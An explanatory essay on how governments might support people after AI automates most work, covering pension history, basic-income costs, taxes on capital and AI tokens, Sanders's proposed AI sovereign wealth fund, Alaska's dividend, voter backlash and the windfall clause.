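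Russia's pensioners could vote, and President Boris Yeltsin hurried to pay their overdue pensions before the 1996 election. The unpaid pensions soon built up again, and the government cleared them in 1997. Votes gave the government a reason to pay, but it also needed the money. A state could run short in the same way in an economy full of productive machines if it could not tax the machines' owners.

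Pensioners kept some influence as Russia became less democratic because they could still protest in large crowds that the police were reluctant to attack. In January 2005, thousands marched and blocked roads after the government replaced their free transport and medicine with small cash payments. The government quickly raised pensions in response.

After Greece nearly went bankrupt in 2010, the European Union and the International Monetary Fund lent it money on condition that it reduce spending, including on pensions. Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly over the next few years, reducing the larger ones most, and abolished holiday bonuses worth two extra months' payments. In 2015 Greece's highest administrative court ruled some of the cuts unconstitutional, but pensioners recovered only a small part of the money. Old people's votes counted for less when governments made the main decisions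 with creditors whom voters could not remove.

Still, younger Greeks without jobs fared worse. In 2012 the government cut the basic unemployment benefit by 22 per cent, to €360 a month, and most people could draw it for no more than a year. Unemployment passed 27 per cent in 2013. Many families lived mainly on a grandparent's reduced pension.

By 2022, Greeks over 65 had 92 per cent of the average income, 10 percentage points more than in 2004. The OECD's *Old-age income poverty* puts their poverty rate at 10 per cent, slightly below the 11.2 per cent for all Greeks. These figures compare older people with other Greeks, so they don't show the fall in living standards that everyone shared. They suggest that pensions held up better than most people's wages. The recovery then helped the young more. Between 2011 and 2022, poverty fell by 7.9 percentage points among those aged 18 to 25 and rose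 by 2.7 points among older people.

Germany has paid old-age pensions since 1891, through two world wars, hyperinflation and several changes of regime. Support for people who don't produce can therefore last for generations, and it is most secure where recipients vote and the people paying for it expect to need it themselves later. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs would expect to need support, so they might vote to make it last while they still had wages to tax. After full automation, most of the money would have to come from owners of capital who never expected to need support, and recipients would depend much more on their own votes to keep it.

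## Plans to pay people who have no work

A government that wanted to support people after full automation could pay everyone a basic income, funded by taxing the owners of machines, land and AI companies. It could also tax the use of AI, or take a share of the AI companies and pay out the returns.

### The cost of a basic income

The US government counts a person living alone as poor below an income of about $16,000 a year, and adds about $5,500 for each further member of a household. Paying $16,000 a year to each of about 270 million adults and $5,500 to each of about 70 million children would cost $4.7 trillion a year, or about 16 per cent of the country's output of roughly $30 trillion. Federal taxes raise a total of about 17 per cent of output.

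The cost after output has grown depends on the price of necessities. In the middle column below, half of what people need, such as rent and heating, rises in price as fast as output grows.

| US output | Prices stay the same | Half of necessities rise with output | All necessities rise with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Doubled | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Quadrupled | 4% | 10% | 16% |

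At 4 per cent, the payment would cost less than Social Security does now. If AI made land and energy scarce enough to produce the figures in the last column, growth wouldn't make the payment easier to afford.

In today's economy the real burden would be smaller than 16 per cent, because most people would pay the money back in tax. An accountant who received $16,000 and paid $16,000 more in tax would cost the government nothing. Two adults sharing a home also need less than twice as much as one. But as people lost their wages, fewer could pay anything back, and the burden would rise towards the full 16 per cent.

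Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that no country has permanently introduced a basic income. In most pilot schemes, people who received one worked about as much as before. These results provide little evidence about whether a government would keep paying for decades.

Iran came close to a national basic income in December 2010, when it cut fuel and bread subsidies and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payment stayed the same for years while prices rose several-fold, so it lost most of its value.

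A law could prevent this by linking the payment to prices. Growiec and colleagues want to link it to income from capital, so that recipients share in growth. They expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases. A link to the price of food and housing would be less generous but would do more to keep people alive if those prices rose faster than owners' incomes.

### Finding something to tax

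Taxes on wages can't pay for this once most wages have gone. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the largest share of output that a tax on work could raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when tax takes more of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when workers receive 60 per cent of income, and falls to 9.5 per cent of output when they receive 10 per cent.

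Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. A 25 per cent sales tax works like a 20 per cent tax on all wages and all existing wealth, since $125 would then buy only $100 worth of goods. It doesn't discourage investment, because owners pay it only when they spend. But people who live on a basic income would pay it too, so the government would have to give them $20,000 to buy what $16,000 buys without the tax.

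A sales tax also raises little if most output goes into building more machines. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AI systems run much of the economy and use a growing share of its output to expand. The government would then have to tax the systems' capital directly. They compare this to a harvest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at 4 per cent. At that tax rate, if AI capital worth 100 grew by 20 per cent a year before tax, the government would collect 4 in the first year and about 18 in the eleventh, assuming it could still enforce the tax on the systems.

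The right tax rate depends on what voters want to achieve. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy where AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace and raises the pay of the engineers who build it. To keep the replaceable workers as well off as before AI, the government has to raise the tax rate for a time but can later lower it, because the economy grows faster than the cost of compensating them. To give them an equal share of the gains, it has to keep raising the rate. If a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate everyone who loses, so the government has to tax the engineers as well.

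Some American states have started with taxes on things that are easy to measure. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) report that Virginia's legislators have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' use of electricity. Companies can respond by building their next data centre elsewhere. Faivre and Cen also note that Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while a minority of senators can block most other bills.

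### A tax on each use of AI

Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to bill customers for using their models. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged a customer. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens. If it couldn't, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. Nobody can yet do the first two reliably, so for now the tax would need the third, which is the most intrusive. Firms could also avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers.

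A bigger gap in the proposal is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only AI services sold to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no tax on the tokens it used, although this kind of use takes away wages. The tax would raise some money from households' use of chatbots, but it couldn't replace the automation tax that Falk and Tsoukalas propose.

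Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from a token tax to dwindle even if firms pay it. In their model, production needs physical equipment, including computers and robots, and instructions from people or AI. Once AI can give all the instructions, software is plentiful but equipment is scarce, so almost all income goes to the equipment's owners. They compare the main proposals on that assumption, with each tax's revenue paid out equally to everyone.

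| Plan | Who owns the equipment | Income inequality after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Partly everyone | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Existing owners | Lower |
| Permits to build computers and robots | Existing owners | Lower |
| Tax on consumption, or on land and energy | Existing owners | Somewhat lower |
| Token tax | Existing owners | Unchanged |

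Universal basic capital would give each person a right to part of the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues also describe a plan, taken from Larsen and others, in which governments would cap the production of robots and AI computers, sell companies permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". The cap would also slow automation, so it needs the kind of agreement that rival states have so far been unable to reach.

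The ranking is based on inequality, which is a poor guide to whether people have enough to live on. An equal payment to everyone does not by itself change the measure Growiec and colleagues use, because the gaps between people stay the same, but $16,000 could keep someone with no other income alive. Their model also leaves out land. If land became the scarce input, a land tax would do much better than the table suggests, though they cite an estimate that natural resources now account for less than 5 per cent of income.

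### Taking a share of the companies

A government can collect a tax in shares instead of cash. In 2025, Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor, and Sarah Polcz proposed this kind of tax for AI companies. If a company with 100 shares issued 100 new ones to a public fund, the fund would own half of it. The company would keep its cash, and each existing shareholder's stake would halve. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

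Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to do this on 18 June 2026. Bearer-Friend told GW Today, in *How Could Tax Policy Mitigate Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence?*, that the bill is based on his and Polcz's idea, although they never named a rate. Sanders chose a rate of 50 per cent, to be taken once from AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public would receive half of only the AI business. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares.

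Senator Bernie Sanders's office values his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5 per cent of it a year would give every American just over $1,000, about one-sixteenth of what a single adult needs to stay above the poverty line. The fund would have to be about 13 times as large to cover the $4.7 trillion cost of a basic income. It might grow that large if AI companies came to earn most of the income in the economy, which is also when people would need the money. Until then, it could only add to other support.

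Many AI companies pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, the public's stake in the companies would fall from half to about 30 per cent after ten years. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. But the fund would own half of the shares, so anyone who relied on its payments would lose as well.

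Korinek and Lockwood favour public stakes in AI companies, which a government could buy with ordinary tax revenue. They see the stakes partly as insurance that would pay little if AI disappointed and a lot if it replaced most workers. They are warier of a sudden tax on existing wealth. In theory, it does less damage than taxing profits every year, because people can't avoid a tax on wealth they have already built up. But after a tax that was meant to happen only once, investors will fear that the government will repeat it.

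CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, objects that an AI fund would raise share prices and help companies promote the idea that AI will replace most workers. It sees no evidence so far that AI will do so. It would prefer that companies give the government non-voting shares instead of paying corporate income tax, which many of them avoid.

AI companies have made smaller offers. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that Sam Altman suggested each leading company give up a 5 per cent stake, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5 per cent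 stake would pay each American about $100 a year.

Anthropic has argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI makes others rich, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Anthropic is also exploring a "digital dividend". President Trump has talked about voluntary government stakes in AI firms, but the White House had released no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The same report says companies might challenge Sanders's bill in court if it became law. The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a milder AI Horizon Fund, to which technology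 firms would contribute to support workers and infrastructure.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents from the Alaska Permanent Fund every year since 1982. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into the fund. Legislators may spend the fund's earnings, but not its principal unless voters amend the constitution again. The fund now holds more than $89 billion, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. That is about $120,000 for each Alaskan.

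| Year | Dividend per person | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First payment |
| 1984 | $331 | Lowest payment |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last year under the original formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor vetoed about half |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices; includes $662 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 | State budget under pressure |

Prices have more than tripled since 1982, so the dividend of 2025 was worth less than a third of the first one.

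For more than thirty years, politicians hardly dared to interfere with Alaska's dividends. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed spending any of the fund's earnings on government. After the oil price collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for dividends in 2016. A state senator sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that residents had no automatic right to the payment, because legislators must approve the money each year.

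Mike Dunleavy was elected governor of Alaska in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, about $3,000. The state has no income tax, so he tried to pay for it by cutting other spending, including $130 million for the state university. His opponents started a campaign to remove him, he reversed some of the cuts, and residents received $1,606. Alaskans have the same argument almost every year. Five per cent of the fund is about $6,000 per resident, and legislators now spend most of what they take from it on schools, roads and other services.

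Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but residents have lost control of their payments, which legislators set in the ordinary budget. Sanders's bill would write the payout rate into law. That is firmer than Alaska's practice, though a later Congress could change the rate with another law.

### Dependence on the state

The main objection to all such plans, which Kulveit and colleagues raise against redistribution, is that a state gains power over people who rely on it for their income. A worker who offends one employer can look for another, but someone who lives on a basic income has only one payer. The state could stop payments to people who joined a protest or moved without permission, and that possibility might keep most people quiet even if the state never acted on it.

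Defenders of public ownership reply that property is harder to take away than a payment. This is partly true, because governments often let benefits fall behind prices, whereas openly confiscating people's shares would alarm other owners and bring lawsuits. But in a public fund like Alaska's, the state owns the shares, and residents get only what it decides to distribute.

Shares in each person's own name would be safer from the government but easier to lose. Between 1992 and 1994, Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs for a few dollars, and others entrusted them to investment funds that collapsed. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to forbid people from selling their basic capital. That would prevent a repeat of what happened in Russia, but a share its owner can't sell is worth only the income it pays, which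 companies or governments can reduce.

Ownership also depends on the same legislature. A Congress that could take half of the AI companies from their present shareholders could later take the public's half. If courts accepted the first transfer as a tax, they might accept the second. Owners are protected mostly because many of them are rich, organised and able to hire lawyers. Giving everyone a share would create many more owners but give each of them little power.

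A government with a large stake in AI companies would also have a motive to favour them and help them grow. Axios, in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), calculates that 2 per cent of a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion. Sanders wants the public's votes to block harmful decisions, but the commissioners would know that slower automation meant smaller dividends, and the voters who received those dividends might object.

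Owning shares is still somewhat better than receiving a payment, especially if several independent trustees hold the shares and courts can enforce each person's claim. Ownership mainly adds delay, because a government has to break more rules to take shares away than to freeze payments. The delay helps only if people can still vote the government out or resist it in the meantime.

### How voters may respond

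In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political scientist Andrew Hall (2026) argues that Americans are anxious about AI but don't yet demand much from politicians. In a January survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, AI was the fastest-rising issue but ranked outside the top 20. When Fox News asked people in April to name the country's most important issue in their own words, at most 1 per cent mentioned AI.

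In a March poll of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57 per cent said AI was moving too fast. Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet 6 per cent put it among their two most important issues.

Hall expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. He admits that the figure is arbitrary. It comes from estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so two points would have been enough to change the result of the 2024 election. Economists in a survey he cites forecast unemployment of 6 per cent in 2030 if AI advances rapidly. That is about two points above the September 2026 rate, so even a fairly moderate forecast comes close to his threshold.

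The politics would differ from those of a recession because the economy would boom as people lost their jobs, whereas in the 1930s the rich lost money too. Hall thinks voters would be furious at being shut out, and that the anger would spread beyond the unemployed, since people judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and children. He expects demands for bans on AI in whole industries and for much higher taxes than AI companies have offered.

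Hall doubts that the companies' offers will satisfy anyone. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, as well as its fund, and Anthropic has floated taxes on computing and help for displaced workers. Hall says that lasting settlements come from people who organise and fight for them, and that voters will treat these plans as a starting point for negotiation. Bismarck's health insurance is a partial exception, because it lasted even though he designed it from above.

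Hall wrote in May that no bill yet addressed mass displacement with populist measures. Sanders's bill appeared a month later, and voters seemed to like it. In a June poll of 1,690 adults by the research firm Verasight, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, according to TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors*. Support was still 64 per cent when the question included Sanders's name, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* cautions that people like redistribution more in the abstract than in detail. Respondents didn't have to weigh lower investment or losses for their own pension funds. Politicians have little reason to act on a widely supported policy when few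 people base their vote on it.

Waiting for a backlash is risky, because people would be bargaining just as employers stopped needing them. Hall proposes writing laws now that take effect only if measured job losses pass a set level, such as laws that make AI companies share their profits. Companies that don't expect mass unemployment should expect such a promise to cost them little. The trigger would need a better measure of lost work than the official unemployment rate.

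### People in countries that own little AI

If an American AI system replaced call-centre staff in Manila, their wages would become profits in California. An American fund would pay dividends to Americans, and none of the American bills would pay anything to the people in Manila who lost their jobs. In Growiec and colleagues' model, inequality inside a country can even fall when foreigners own its AI, but only because the income has gone abroad.

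The best-known plan is the windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the share they give away should rise with a company's profit as a percentage of world output.

| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
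| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.41 trillion and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $488 billion in all. If this were shared among about 10 billion people, each would get about $49. If it went only to the poorest billion, each would get about $490, which would make a great difference to someone living on $3 a day.

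O'Keefe and colleagues chose a promise because a company can sign one without waiting for legislation, and because the money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue. They also argue that signing early costs little, because such profits are unlikely at that stage. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120 billion, and only 1 per cent of the excess until profit reached $1.2 trillion. AI could put many people out of work long before any company earned that much. The profits might also be spread over a dozen companies, none earning enough to owe much.

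No leading AI company seems to have adopted the clause. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised any profit above that to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company instead. The non-profit can spend its money abroad, but poor countries have no claim on it.

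Poorer countries could also tax AI themselves. Irwin and colleagues propose collecting their token tax where the customer lives, so a country without AI companies would still get revenue. But the sums could be small. If people in a country of 50 million spent $1 billion a year on AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise $2 per person a year. Taxing business use as well would raise more. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together to make retaliation harder.

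Governments have been negotiating a United Nations tax convention since 2025 and aim to finish in 2027. One part of it concerns services that companies sell across borders. The United States walked out of the talks at the start.

Sending money to people abroad is easier than getting rich countries to provide it. The charity GiveDirectly has been sending adults in some Kenyan villages about 75 cents a day through their mobile phones since around 2018, and promised some of them twelve years of payments. Paying a billion people that much would cost about $270 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of American output. Rich countries' foreign aid has long averaged about a third of 1 per cent of their national income, and several, including the United States, cut it sharply in 2025.
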